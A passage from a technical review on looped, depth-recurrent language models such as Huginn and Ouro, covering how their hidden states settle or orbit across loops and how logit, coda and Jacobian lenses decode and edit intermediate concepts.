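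For many tokens, the hidden state moved to a point and stayed there. For others, it went into an orbit, or repeating path. This happened on the "3" in an arithmetic problem that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette", and it was also common on words such as "makes" and "thinks". On the word "wrong", the state drifted steadily in one direction, a pattern that Geiping and colleagues call a slider.

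Geiping and colleagues suggest a use for each of the unusual patterns. Orbits might work like the periodic patterns that other researchers had found in ordinary transformers trained on arithmetic, although Huginn's orbits also occur outside arithmetic, on words that determine the structure of the reply. A steady drift could let the model count its loops. They based these suggestions on the shapes of the paths and did not alter an orbit or a drift to see whether the output changed.

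Huginn's design also gives some reason to doubt the counting idea. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) uses the same design and explains that the random starting state and input injection discourage the model from memorising the number of loops. But this only explains why the design was chosen, and a trained model could still learn to count.

### Does the starting state matter?

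Huginn starts from random noise, so two runs on the same prompt could in principle end in different places. In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) call a model path independent if it reaches the same long-run behaviour from any starting state. The rule $x_{t+1} = (x_t + 1)/2$ is path independent because it halves the distance to 1 at every step, wherever it starts. The rule $x_{t+1} = x_t + 1$ is not path independent, since its result depends on the starting value and the number of steps. The long-run behaviour can be a repeating cycle as well as a fixed point, so a model with orbits can still be path independent.

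Anil and colleagues measure path independence by swapping end states between inputs. They run a model on inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ until it reaches end states $z_1'$ and $z_2'$. Then they run $x_1$ again starting from $z_2'$, and $x_2$ starting from $z_1'$, which gives new end states $z_1''$ and $z_2''$. The score is the average cosine similarity

$$\text{AA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\cos(z_1'', z_1') + \cos(z_2'', z_2')\big],$$

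and a value of 1 means that the starting state left no trace in the direction of the end state. On tasks such as finding paths through mazes, models with higher scores did better on problems harder than those in training. Starting from random noise or varying the number of steps during training improved performance on harder problems, while penalising path independence reduced it. Huginn's training includes both a random start and a random number of loops.

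Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn from several random starting states and compared the paths its hidden state took. The same fixed points, orbits and drifts appeared each time. This is an easier test than starting from another prompt's end state, which might be harder to move away from than meaningless noise. They also found that starting each new token from the previous token's final state saved one or two loops on average.

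### A fixed point for each layer

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) also looked inside the repeated block. They studied four looped models: Huginn, Ouro (1.4 billion parameters), Parcae (770 million), and Retrofitted Llama, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped one.

If a block of $k$ layers $B_1, \ldots, B_k$ has reached a fixed point $X'$, then

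$$B_k(\cdots B_2(B_1(X'))\cdots) = X'.$$

Applying $B_1$ to both sides shows that the state after the first layer, $Y' = B_1(X')$, also returns to itself after one full loop. By the same argument, every other layer has its own fixed point, so the state visits the same series of points on every loop. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point. The state changes only within a loop, whereas in an orbit the state at the end of the block also keeps changing from one loop to the next.

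They ran the four models on 256 arithmetic problems from GSM8k and measured how far each layer's state was from its value after 128 loops. Huginn, Retrofitted Llama and Parcae settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. Ouro trained with only four loops, so its drift may come from running it far beyond that number. But *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test at four loops that points the same way. When each token could attend only to the final-loop versions of earlier tokens, Huginn's accuracy on GSM8k barely changed, but Ouro's collapsed.

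Attention patterns settle along with the states. For a given layer, let $S_t$ be the attention weights at loop $t$ and $X_t$ the layer's input. Blayney and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert S_t - S_{t-1} \rVert \;\le\; \frac{2LB\kappa}{\sqrt{d}}\, \lVert X_t - X_{t-1} \rVert,$$

where $B$ limits the size of the inputs, $\kappa$ is the size of the layer's attention matrices, $d$ is their inner dimension, and $L$ limits how sharply the softmax function can respond. All of these stay constant across loops because the layer reuses the same weights. If the input changes little, then so does the attention.

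Over eight loops, each layer's attention was most similar to its own attention in other loops. This was true even of Ouro, whose state changes less with each loop but doesn't reach a fixed point. Small changes can add up, and Ouro's attention patterns did shift over many more loops. A small change between two loops therefore doesn't show that the state has settled.

### Each loop repeats the same stages

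In an ordinary transformer, some layers tend to spread information between tokens, middle layers to build representations useful for classifying the text, and late layers to refine the prediction of the next word. Blayney and colleagues found that most of their looped models go through all of these stages in every loop, rather than dividing them among the loops.

Part of the evidence is a mixing score, which measures how widely each token spreads its attention. For a text of $T$ tokens,

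$$\text{mixing} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} \frac{H(A_{i})}{\log i},$$

where $A_i$ holds the attention weights of token $i$ and $H$ is their entropy. The score is 0 if every token attends to a single position and 1 if attention is spread evenly. Blayney and colleagues compared how the score rises and falls within one loop with how it changes over the full depth of a comparable ordinary model. The correlation was 0.89 for Retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae and 0.47 for Ouro. The result for Retrofitted Llama is the least surprising, because it inherited its layers from an ordinary Llama. Parcae and Ouro developed the pattern during their own training.

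Huginn is the exception, with a correlation of −0.24. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to its repeated normalisation of the hidden state, which prevents the very large values that drive these stages in other models. They support this explanation with an experiment on Retrofitted Llama, whose stages no longer resembled those of an ordinary model once they removed the source of such values.

Huginn's early loops make information about the right answer easier to extract, even though each loop repeats the same stages. Blayney and colleagues trained linear probes on Huginn's states to pick the right answer to multiple-choice science questions. The probes' accuracy rose sharply over about the first ten loops and then levelled off.

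### How common are orbits?

Blayney and colleagues also searched for orbits and drifts in every token of the GSM8k test questions. In Huginn, the results depended on the system prompt, the instructions placed before the question. Geiping and colleagues' orbit plots used a long system prompt that described Huginn as a careful, methodical assistant.

| System prompt | Tokens that did not settle | Problems with at least one such token |
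|---|---|---|
| Long description of the assistant | 0.14% | 2.81% |
| Same length, all padding tokens | 0.05% | 0.83% |
| None | 0.02% | 0.76% |
| Short instruction about mathematics | 0.01% | 0.45% |

Retrofitted Llama had almost no such tokens with any prompt. The original examples of orbits are therefore real but unusual, and they came from the prompt that produces the most orbits. The table is also evidence against arithmetic as the main cause, because the arithmetic is the same in every row, yet unsettled tokens are seven times as common with the long description as with no prompt.

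The search is likely to miss small orbits. It first labels a token as settled if at least 90% of its states have a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more to its final state, and it looks for orbits and drifts only among the remaining tokens. A token whose states circle closely around an end point would therefore count as settled. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting plots and warn that the percentages depend on these choices, though unsettled tokens were rare under every setting they tried.

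### Why input injection helps

Blayney and colleagues partly explain which models settle by separating the linear part of the update from the rest:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + N(x_t, e).$$

Here $x_t$ is the hidden state, $e$ is the encoded prompt, $A$ and $B$ are matrices, and $N$ contains everything nonlinear, including the attention layers. Leaving out $N$ and applying the rule $t$ times gives

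$$x_t = A^t x_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} A^k B e.$$

Whether the linear part settles depends on the spectral radius $\rho(A)$, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $A$. If $\rho(A)$ is below 1, $A^t$ shrinks to zero and the effect of the starting state $x_0$ disappears. The sum approaches $(I - A)^{-1}Be$, which depends only on the prompt. Without input injection, the block adds its output to an unchanged copy of the state, so $A$ is the identity matrix and $\rho(A) = 1$. The linear part then preserves the whole state and has no tendency to settle.

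With injection, $A$ is the half of the input-joining matrix that acts on the state. Blayney and colleagues prove that the usual random initialisation makes $\rho(A)$ less than 1 in very wide models. It can stay below 1 after training. It was 0.48 in Retrofitted Llama, and 0.45 and 0.52 in two other models converted in a similar way.

This analysis doesn't apply to Huginn or Ouro, because both normalise the hidden state itself and their updates don't have the form above. The spectral radius of Huginn's matrix, 0.24, therefore can't explain why Huginn settles. Even for the other models, the analysis leaves out the nonlinear part, which could keep the state moving when $\rho(A)$ is small.

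Blayney and colleagues provide more direct support with experiments on 12-layer models with random weights and various normalisation schemes. Most of the models settled with injection, and none did without it. Ouro's normalisation scheme was unstable with or without injection, so adding injection to Ouro might not be enough to stop its drift. In one model without injection, the state grew so large that each loop's contribution barely changed its direction. The cosine similarity between loops was therefore high, which made the model appear to have settled when it hadn't.

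They also trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number, $\rho$, replaced $A$. Training used an average of eight loops and never more than 16. At $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond 16 loops. At $\rho = 0.25$, the state and prediction quality remained steady up to 128 loops.

The training method also affects how well a model handles extra loops. Huang and colleagues trained Huginn-style models with a fixed five loops and then ran them for 64. The extra loops raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by over 25% when training had passed gradients back through all five loops, but by at most 2% when gradients had passed through only the last two. Huginn's own training also cut gradients short, which may partly explain its tendency to settle.

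### Tokens settle at different times

Huang and colleagues measured when each token in Huginn settles. If $h_t^r$ is the state of token $t$ after loop $r$, its relative change is

$$\rho_{r,t} = \frac{\lVert h_t^r - h_t^{r-1} \rVert}{\lVert h_t^{r-1} \rVert + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A token's convergence depth is the first loop from which this change stays below 2% for the rest of the run.

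Tokens in the same text settled at different depths, and later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones. The rank correlation between a token's position and its convergence depth was only 0.14. Every token can attend to earlier tokens that may still be changing, but it can settle before them if it pays them little attention or if their remaining changes affect it too little to cross the threshold. A slowly drifting state also counts as settled, even if it moves 1% per loop in the same direction.

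The number of loops a token takes to converge isn't a reliable measure of how much calculation it needs. Geiping and colleagues stopped Huginn when two successive loops gave nearly the same prediction, and recorded the number of loops for different kinds of exam question. Moral scenario questions took an average of 3.5 more loops than high school mathematics questions. Moral questions may be harder for Huginn, or it may just have more possible ways to word the answer.

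### Do continuous thoughts settle?

Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, applied similar measurements to Coconut and CODI. They recorded six thoughts for each of 8,792 arithmetic problems, using GPT-2 models. They also tested versions of both models trained with SIM-CoT's supervision of each thought. Their main measure compares the lengths of successive steps between thoughts $z_t$:

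$$\lambda(t) = \log \frac{\lVert z_{t+1} - z_t \rVert}{\lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert}.$$

A negative value means the steps are getting shorter, and a positive one means they are getting longer. CODI's values were negative throughout, while Coconut's had a sharp positive spike at the third step. Duraipandian and colleagues conclude that CODI behaves as a "stable attractor" and Coconut as an "unstable expanding system", which they connect with exploring several reasoning paths. SIM-CoT made CODI's steps shrink more and removed Coconut's spike.

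Six thoughts give only five steps and four values of $\lambda$, too few to establish a system's long-run behavior. Coconut's spike also follows an unusually short step between the second and third thoughts, so a return to the normal step length would produce a spike even without exploration. In ordinary CODI, the steps stayed roughly the same length on average and tended to reverse direction, which looks more like moving back and forth than approaching a point.

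The geometry of these paths is also a weak indicator of whether an answer is right. The average paths for right and wrong answers were nearly identical when plotted along Coconut's two main directions of variation. The paper's discussion associates right answers with longer paths in Coconut and shorter ones in CODI, but its appendix reports slightly longer paths for right answers in both. Duraipandian and colleagues acknowledge that linking these patterns to reasoning would require causal tests.

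Another reason not to treat a continuous-thought model as a looped one is that each thought adds a position to the sequence, so the next thought could differ even if the previous two were identical.

### What a settled or orbiting state can mean

*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats reaching a fixed point as a sign that reasoning is complete. This is plausible for a model that refines an answer until it needs no more changes, but models can also settle for other reasons. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that it is trivial to build a model that settles on the same state for every input, and that such a model is useless. A useful fixed point has to vary with the prompt, and even then the answer it encodes may be wrong.

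A state can also be correct and settled even though the loops contributed little to it. In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) trained models in which a transformer proposes an output and a second network refines it until it reaches a fixed point. During training, the proposals moved so close to the fixed point that removing the refinement at test time barely hurt performance. Coconut's loops are idle on ProsQA, where Aswal and colleagues found that its thoughts barely change after the first.

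Orbits are just as ambiguous, because rotation is common in systems that apply the same function repeatedly. Near a fixed point, the distance from it changes approximately by a matrix $J$:

$$s_{i+1} - s^* \approx J\,(s_i - s^*).$$

If $J$ has a pair of complex eigenvalues $re^{\pm i\omega}$, each loop rotates one component of the state by an angle $\omega$ and multiplies its size by $r$. When $r$ is slightly below 1, the state spirals inwards so slowly that it may look like an orbit. Rotation can occur without training. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that the state circles without settling in some looped blocks with random weights, and *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026) finds that the amount and direction of rotation differ between random initialisations of the same architecture.

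*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on $J$, damping the update eliminates oscillations without moving the fixed points. The proof doesn't rule out that the oscillations were useful before the hidden state reached a fixed point.

Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, tested how oscillation in the hidden state affects two looped models that solve puzzles, FPRM and HRM. They waited until the state was close to a solution and split its remaining distance into an oscillating part and everything else. Then they halved or deleted the oscillating part once and let the model continue normally. In FPRM, deleting it made the rest of the state settle sooner and left the decoded answer unchanged. But suppressing FPRM's oscillation continuously from an earlier point, before the output had stabilised, lowered performance, which suggests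 that the oscillation was useful early on and only caused delay near the end.

Neither model is a language model, so this result doesn't settle what Huginn's orbits do. The evidence from Huginn is indirect. In the GSM8k problem with the largest orbit, Blayney and colleagues found that the attention stages barely changed from loop to loop, so the orbit did not disrupt them. The orbit could still carry information that attention statistics don't capture. Deleting the orbiting part of the state for the "3" in Claire's omelette, first at an early loop and then at a late one, would show whether the answer depends on it.

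## Can the intermediate loops be decoded into words?

Researchers can read part of what a looped model computes before its last loop. Ouro's hidden state is easy to decode at the end of each loop, because training made it so, but hard to decode between those points. Huginn's hidden state is weakly readable in almost every loop. The decoded words usually show the model's current prediction for its next word, and sometimes a concept that it never outputs. They rarely form a sequence of reasoning steps.

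The plain logit lens, which applies the output layer directly to an intermediate state, often gives poor readings. Three refinements first convert the state into a form the output layer can decode.

### Refining the logit lens

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, give a general formula for lenses of this kind:

$$p_{\text{lens}}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(A h + b)\big).$$

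The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ transform the hidden state $h$ before it reaches the output layer $W$. In the logit lens, $A$ is the identity matrix and $b$ is zero, so $h$ reaches $W$ unchanged.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, proposed learning a separate $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the translation, to minimise

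$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_{\text{lens}}(h_\ell)\big)\big],$$

the average divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction. The translation helps because different layers can represent the same information along different directions. In two of the models that Belrose and colleagues tested, the logit lens often just returned the word the model had last read. The tuned lens came closer to the final prediction in ordinary transformers with up to 20 billion parameters.

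For Huginn, the coda lens sends a state $s$ through the coda $C$ before decoding it:

$$p_{\text{coda}}(s) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(C(\text{norm}(s)))\big).$$

This lens needs no extra training, because the coda was trained with the rest of Huginn. But in training the coda only received states from the end of a loop, so its readings of states from the middle of a loop are less reliable.

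The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses the model's own response to small changes. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, define it for an early state $h_v$ and a later target state $h_t$ as

$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right].$$

Each entry of $J_v$ gives how much one coordinate of the later state changes, on average across many texts, when one coordinate of the early state increases slightly. Multiplying $h_v$ by $J_v$ and applying the output layer shows which words the early state tends to promote.

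Averaging across texts can hide real effects. If a small change to the early state pushes the later state one way in half of the texts and the opposite way in the other half, the average effect is zero and the lens shows nothing, even though the change mattered in every text. Such cancellation becomes more common as the distance between the two states grows.

Tuned lenses have a different weakness. They are trained to predict the final output, so they can "skip ahead" past what a state currently represents. Pettyjohn and colleagues credit this observation to the inventors of the Jacobian lens. In a question about Italy's old currency, for example, a tuned lens might show "lira" when the model has only worked out the country.

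Nobody appears to have published a tuned lens for a looped model. Wang and Reid found that earlier decoding work on such models had used only fixed readouts, like the logit and coda lenses. A tuned lens would add little at the ends of Ouro's loops, because training already fits those states to the output layer. It could be more useful for Huginn and for the middle of Ouro's loops.

### Short sums in Huginn

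In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues looked for intermediate results in Huginn while it worked on arithmetic problems such as (9+8)×2. They told it to return only the final answer, gave it four examples that showed answers but no working, and ran it for 16 loops. Huginn answered 19% of the 2,000 problems correctly.

The two lenses gave very different readings of the same hidden states. After the last of the four looped layers, the logit lens gave words like "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first looped layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words like "answer" and "clarification". The rank of the final answer swung up and down within every loop in Huginn, whereas in ordinary transformers the decoded guess tends to improve smoothly from layer to layer.

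The coda lens probably works best after the last looped layer because the coda takes its input there. Lu and colleagues suggest that this layer's output may look unusual through the logit lens because it has to feed both the coda and the next loop. The digits are weak evidence of calculation, since some could be numbers from the question.

To test for step-by-step reasoning, Lu and colleagues selected 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. For 2×3+1, the intermediate result is 6 and the final result is 7. If Huginn worked through the steps in order, 6 should rise towards the top of the vocabulary ranking before 7 does. They tracked the ranks of both digits with each lens, at the layer where that lens worked best.

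Both digits rose quickly in rank in the first few loops, and the final result generally ranked above the intermediate one. Lu and colleagues mention that the two swapped ranks around the sixth loop in most examples, which might mean Huginn was using the intermediate result to revise its answer. They did not test this explanation, and the other looped layers showed no clearer sequence.

A better baseline would have strengthened the experiment. Lu and colleagues compared the intermediate and final results with the word "the", which was never a plausible answer. All four solved examples had single-digit answers, so every digit should have risen as Huginn identified the kind of answer needed. Tracking a digit that was neither result would have shown whether 6 rose because of the calculation.

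Extra loops also barely improved Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K when it had to answer immediately. It scored 3.11% with four loops and 4.93% with 32, with no further improvement up to 256 loops. With a written chain of thought and 64 loops, it scored 24.87% under strict marking and 38.13% under lenient marking. The low scores without a written chain of thought suggest that Huginn may have done little latent reasoning for researchers to find, at least on arithmetic.

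Lu and colleagues found little evidence of a latent chain of thought, but they don't rule one out. The intermediate result might appear and disappear within a single loop, or lie along directions that neither lens can decode. Trained probes can find such information. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) used them to recover intermediate steps from small looped transformers trained on a path-following task.

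### How Huginn's guess changes

Later loops do change Huginn's predictions, even if they don't correspond to separate steps. BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, an undated 30-hour project, gives an example from the coda lens. When Huginn calculated 732+359=1091, its top guess for the third digit of the answer was 0 until loop 23, when it changed to the correct digit, 9. Stopping after 16 loops would have produced a wrong answer. The example doesn't show how Huginn corrected the digit.

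Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, measured such changes across eight looped models. They decoded the state after every loop through each model's own output path, which in Huginn includes the coda. For each word a model wrote, they recorded the first loop after which the model's top prediction no longer changed.

Huginn's top prediction had settled by the first loop for 33% of words, and it took 8–11 of the model's 16 loops to settle for 90%. It changed 1.4–1.7 times per word on average. In Ouro and two other models, the top prediction had settled by the first loop for 76–89% of words. For most words, decoding Ouro's early loops would therefore show the final choice but little of how the model reached it.

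### Following Italy through Ouro

Wang and Reid fitted Jacobian lenses to Ouro and Huginn to see more than the next word, using 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. They treated every application of a layer as a separate layer, which gives the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro 192 layers and Huginn 68 at 16 loops. For comparison, they used Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers.

Their first lens for Ouro targeted the final state and showed only punctuation throughout the first three loops. Lenses that targeted the end of each loop revealed meaningful words in those same loops.

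The logit lens is enough to decode Ouro's state at the end of each loop. Its top word matched the model's final choice for 60% of tokens after the first loop and 92% after the third. In a separate test on eight prompts, the top word in the middle of a loop matched the word Ouro wrote at only 1–7% of positions. One layer before the end of the last loop, agreement with the final choice was still only 71%. Training therefore made the state readable at the ends of the four loops and left the rest of the computation in another form.

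Wang and Reid also cite Ouro's exit gate as evidence that most of the work is done by the third loop. The gate's average probabilities of stopping after each of the four loops were 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49. These figures don't involve a lens, but they still depend partly on the output layer. According to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), the gate's second training stage taught it to judge whether another loop would be worthwhile. The figures also support the claim only partly, because nearly half the probability falls on the fourth loop.

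The Jacobian lenses show what changes between loops. One prompt began, "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In the middle layers of the first loop, the lens gave words related to a literal boot, such as "footwear" and "shoe". In the second loop it gave "Italy", which does not appear in the prompt, and this stayed readable in the third and fourth loops.

Answers became readable after different numbers of loops for different prompts. "Paris" was the top word after one loop when the question was about the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For 47+38, "eighty" appeared at the end of the second loop, but the full answer did not settle until the middle layers of the fourth. Wang and Reid infer from a few selected prompts that harder tasks take more loops, but Olszowiec and colleagues found no such trend across the five difficulty levels of a mathematics test. In every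 model, the number of top-word changes per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels.

Ouro doesn't seem to carry "Italy" from loop to loop in the same form. The lens could follow the concept from the middle of a loop to that loop's end, but not from the middle of the second loop to the middle of the third, although both states contained it. Distance alone doesn't explain the failure, because a lens followed "Italy" across 39 layers in Qwen, and the failures in Ouro spanned 32–60 layers. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop converts its results into a form close to words, which the next loop has to encode again.

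A related question asked what currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira. Wang and Reid counted how often each concept appeared in the lens's output across layers and word positions. The count for "Italy", the concept that leads to the right answer, rose from 177 in the first loop to 390 in the last, while the count for "euro", the wrong answer, peaked at 259 in the second loop and then fell to 188. Huginn answered "the Euro", and its count for Italy and related words was only 5 across all layers.

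### Two loops at a time in Huginn

Huginn's intermediate states are unusually close to words, though much less readable than Ouro's loop ends. From about the fourth loop to the last, the logit lens's top word matched the word Huginn wrote next at 15–25% of positions, about as often in late loops as in early ones. In Qwen's middle layers, the match rate never exceeded 9%.

Wang and Reid attribute this to training with a random number of loops. This can only be part of the explanation, because that training never applied the output layer to those states without first running the coda.

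The Jacobian lens gives clearer readings in Huginn, but each lens works only for the one or two loops before its target. On a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, a lens aimed at the fourth loop ranked "Tokyo" first at loops 2 and 3. A lens aimed at the eighth loop did so at loop 7, and lenses aimed at the twelfth and sixteenth loops did so just before those loops. "Tokyo" was therefore available early and stayed available, but no single lens could show this.

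Lenses for different loops of Huginn are almost interchangeable. Wang and Reid fitted separate lenses for the eighth and twelfth loops, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.9991 at the same distance from their targets. Shifting one by a single loop lowered the similarity to 0.43. On average, a layer's effect on the state a fixed number of loops later hardly depends on which loop the layer is in. Researchers could therefore fit a lens for one loop and reuse it for the others, which would also reduce the compute needed to try a tuned lens on Huginn.

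### False trends from lens distance

A lens that works better near its target can make an unchanging state appear to develop. If a lens finds 40 concepts in a state one loop before its target but only 5 in the same state four loops before, four identical states in a row would appear to gain concepts simply because each is closer to the target.

Wang and Reid found that their choice of lenses affected how many readable concepts they counted in Huginn. They first used lenses aimed at the ends of loops 4, 8, 12 and 16. The count rose over the loops, as if information were accumulating, but the later states were also closer to the targets of the lenses used to read them. When Wang and Reid added a lens for every loop, the rise disappeared. The count for each loop stayed between 31 and 44 through the middle of the computation, then jumped to 92 in the coda.

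Comparisons between models need the same caution, because a lens that spans one loop covers 48 layers in Ouro and four in Huginn. Wang and Reid therefore compare states at equal distances from their targets. They also warn that a reading taken outside a lens's working range doesn't describe the state.

### Changing the prompt partway through

"Tokyo" could persist in Huginn because the hidden state stores it, or because each loop recomputes it from the prompt, which is injected every time. Wang and Reid tested this by changing the injected prompt partway through a run without altering the hidden state. They used three pairs of prompts, each pair differing by one word, swapped them in both directions, and varied the loop at which the swap happened.

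Huginn gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 combinations, even when the swap came at loop 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two loops, and the new one ranked near the top within about four. If Huginn had stored its answer, the old answer would have survived at least some of the late swaps. This extends Geiping and colleagues' finding that Huginn reaches similar states from different random starts, because here it recovered from a state built for another question. But the paired prompts were nearly identical, so recovery may have been easier than with unrelated questions.

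Weakening the injected prompt had an equally strong effect. At 75% of its normal strength, at least seven of eight prompts still produced the usual next word. At 25% or less, none did, even when only the last four loops were affected. When the prompt was removed entirely from loop 8 onward, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop and then to around 40,000, about chance level. The swap is the cleaner test, because removing the prompt gives the network an input that never occurred in training. Both tests suggest that Huginn keeps recomputing its answer and that its hidden state retains information for only about two loops.

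### Swapping, deleting and inserting concepts

Wang and Reid also used their lenses to edit hidden states. If $u$ is the row of the output layer that belongs to a word, the lens gives that word a direction in the earlier state:

$$d = \frac{J_v^{\top}u}{\lVert J_v^{\top}u \rVert}.$$

Adding a multiple of $d$ inserts the concept, and subtracting $(h \cdot d)\,d$ deletes it. To swap two concepts, the experimenters take the state's component along one concept's direction and move it to the other concept's direction. The table shows the main results. The deletion tests used only questions that the model had answered correctly.

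| Edit | Outcome measured | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro 2.6B | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a concept the model is about to name | New concept among top five words | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Insert an unrelated concept and ask for it | Inserted concept is the top word | 0% | 31% | 0% |
| Swap an intermediate concept in two-step questions | Answer follows the new concept | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| Swap an intermediate concept in questions about countries, months, animals and numbers | Answer follows the new concept | 42% | 38% | 13% |
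| Delete a concept the question depends on | Answer stays correct | 72% | 71% | 61% |
| Delete the ten leading concept directions | Answer stays correct | 64% | 0% | 4% |
| Delete an unrelated word | Answer stays correct | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The control in the last row shows that the effects depend on which concept the experimenters remove. Deleting ten random word directions also did little harm, and 88–97% of answers stayed correct. The decoded concepts therefore have a causal role in the answers. Huginn's low scores for swapping intermediate concepts are harder to interpret, since it answered only 28% and 44% of those questions correctly without any edit.

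In Ouro, an edit worked best when Wang and Reid applied it in every remaining loop. Swapping an intermediate concept in loops 2, 3 and 4 redirected 38% of answers, compared with 21–29% when they swapped it in only one of these loops. When an edit in loop 2 alone failed, the new answer typically ranked 7th at the end of that loop but 44th by the end of loop 4, and the original answer returned to first place. When an edit in loop 4 alone failed, the original answer was already in first place and the edit was too weak to displace it.

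Ouro can't undo every edit. Deleting one concept in loop 2 never changed a correct answer, but deleting the ten leading directions there left only 14% of answers correct. Ouro receives the prompt only once, so later loops have to rebuild a missing concept from what remains in the hidden states. If "Italy" is deleted, they may still be able to recover it from the boot and the currency. The wider deletion probably removes those clues too.

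In Huginn, swapping or deleting a concept in just the last stretch of loops had the same effect as doing so in all three stretches that Wang and Reid edited. Editing a single concept in the stretch before it had little or no effect. This fits the two-loop memory from the prompt swaps. It also means that editing an early loop would probably not correct Huginn's reasoning, even if the loop had been decoded accurately.

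Swapping concepts worked much better in Huginn than inserting them. Huginn named the new concept in 124 of 126 trials when that concept replaced one that Huginn was about to output. When Wang and Reid instead inserted a concept unrelated to the current computation and asked Huginn what it was thinking of, none of the 97 concepts reached the top 100 words. The strongest insertion of "lightning" raised the word from rank 15,969 to 3,151 in Huginn, compared with 7,524 to 8 in Ouro.

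Wang and Reid link Ouro's success to its training, which required a prediction after every loop. That is plausible, but they tested only one model of each kind, and Ouro and Huginn also differ in size, data and input injection. The 98% result involves changing a word shortly before it is output, which is closer to editing the output than to changing a line of reasoning. Huginn's ability to name its upcoming words is therefore not evidence that it could report everything in its hidden state.

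The Jacobian lens may miss some content. It measures influence on a later state, so it cannot detect a concept the model holds but isn't using. When Wang and Reid asked the models to bring an absent concept to mind, the lens could read it no better than concepts they had not asked for. When they gave the models lists of words to remember, the lens found between 0.7 and 2.4 words, and reading the same lens a different way roughly doubled those numbers. These results don't show whether the models forgot the words or kept them in a form the lens misses, a distinction that would matter for using the lens to detect a hidden plan.

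Most of the results for Ouro also held for its "Thinking" version, which was trained further on written reasoning. Editing a single loop was again less effective than editing all remaining loops, and the model still named 31% of inserted concepts.

### Do the two studies of Huginn conflict?

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Lu and colleagues found that the final answer to a sum rises in the first few loops, and Wang and Reid found that "Tokyo" is readable by the second or third. Neither pattern shows intermediate steps appearing in order. Wang and Reid establish that meaningful concepts persist in Huginn's states and influence its output, but this does not establish that Huginn carries out a chain of thought. Their clearest example of an intermediate concept replacing a wrong answer comes from Ouro, not Huginn. In their tests of arithmetic-like content, swapping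 numbers never redirected an answer in either looped model.

The two studies disagree about one measurement. Lu and colleagues found that the logit lens fails after the last of the four looped layers, whereas Wang and Reid found that it assigns the most probability to the correct next word at that layer. Averaging may explain part of the difference. Lu and colleagues averaged ranks, so a few very bad readings could make the result much worse, while Wang and Reid averaged probabilities, so a few very good readings could raise it. Lu and colleagues also decoded only the position just before the answer to a sum, while Wang and Reid decoded every position in eight chat prompts and their replies. Many of those positions come before an easily predicted word, which the logit lens might decode even if it fails on the result of a calculation. Running both measures on the same sums and chats would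 show whether the layer, the task or the averaging is responsible.

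## Does each loop carry out one step of an algorithm?

In small looped transformers trained on tasks with known steps, a loop often carries out about one step of an algorithm. But the number of steps per loop depends on the training and can differ between loops of the same model. Decoding studies of Huginn and Ouro have not found an orderly sequence of steps, except where researchers trained Ouro further on a step-by-step task.

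To state the hypothesis precisely, suppose that a known procedure starts from $s$ and applies the same rule $f$ at every step:

$$z_1 = f(s), \qquad z_{k+1} = f(z_k).$$

According to the hypothesis, the hidden state after loop $k$ encodes $z_k$, and the next loop uses it to compute $z_{k+1}$. A probe can test whether the hidden state encodes $z_k$, but testing whether the next loop uses it requires an intervention. If a researcher replaces $z_k$ in the hidden state with a different value, the remaining loops should continue from that value.

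This hypothesis is stronger than two claims that are easily confused with it. The first is that a looped model can express the algorithm, meaning that some choice of weights would make it run the algorithm. For example, Sesodia and colleagues cite an earlier proof that each loop can simulate one step of a written chain of thought. The second claim is that training produces such weights. Both claims could be true of a model that takes two steps in one loop and none in the next. Correct answers don't establish the hypothesis either, since CODI solved many long polynomial chains while keeping only the last one or two intermediate values.

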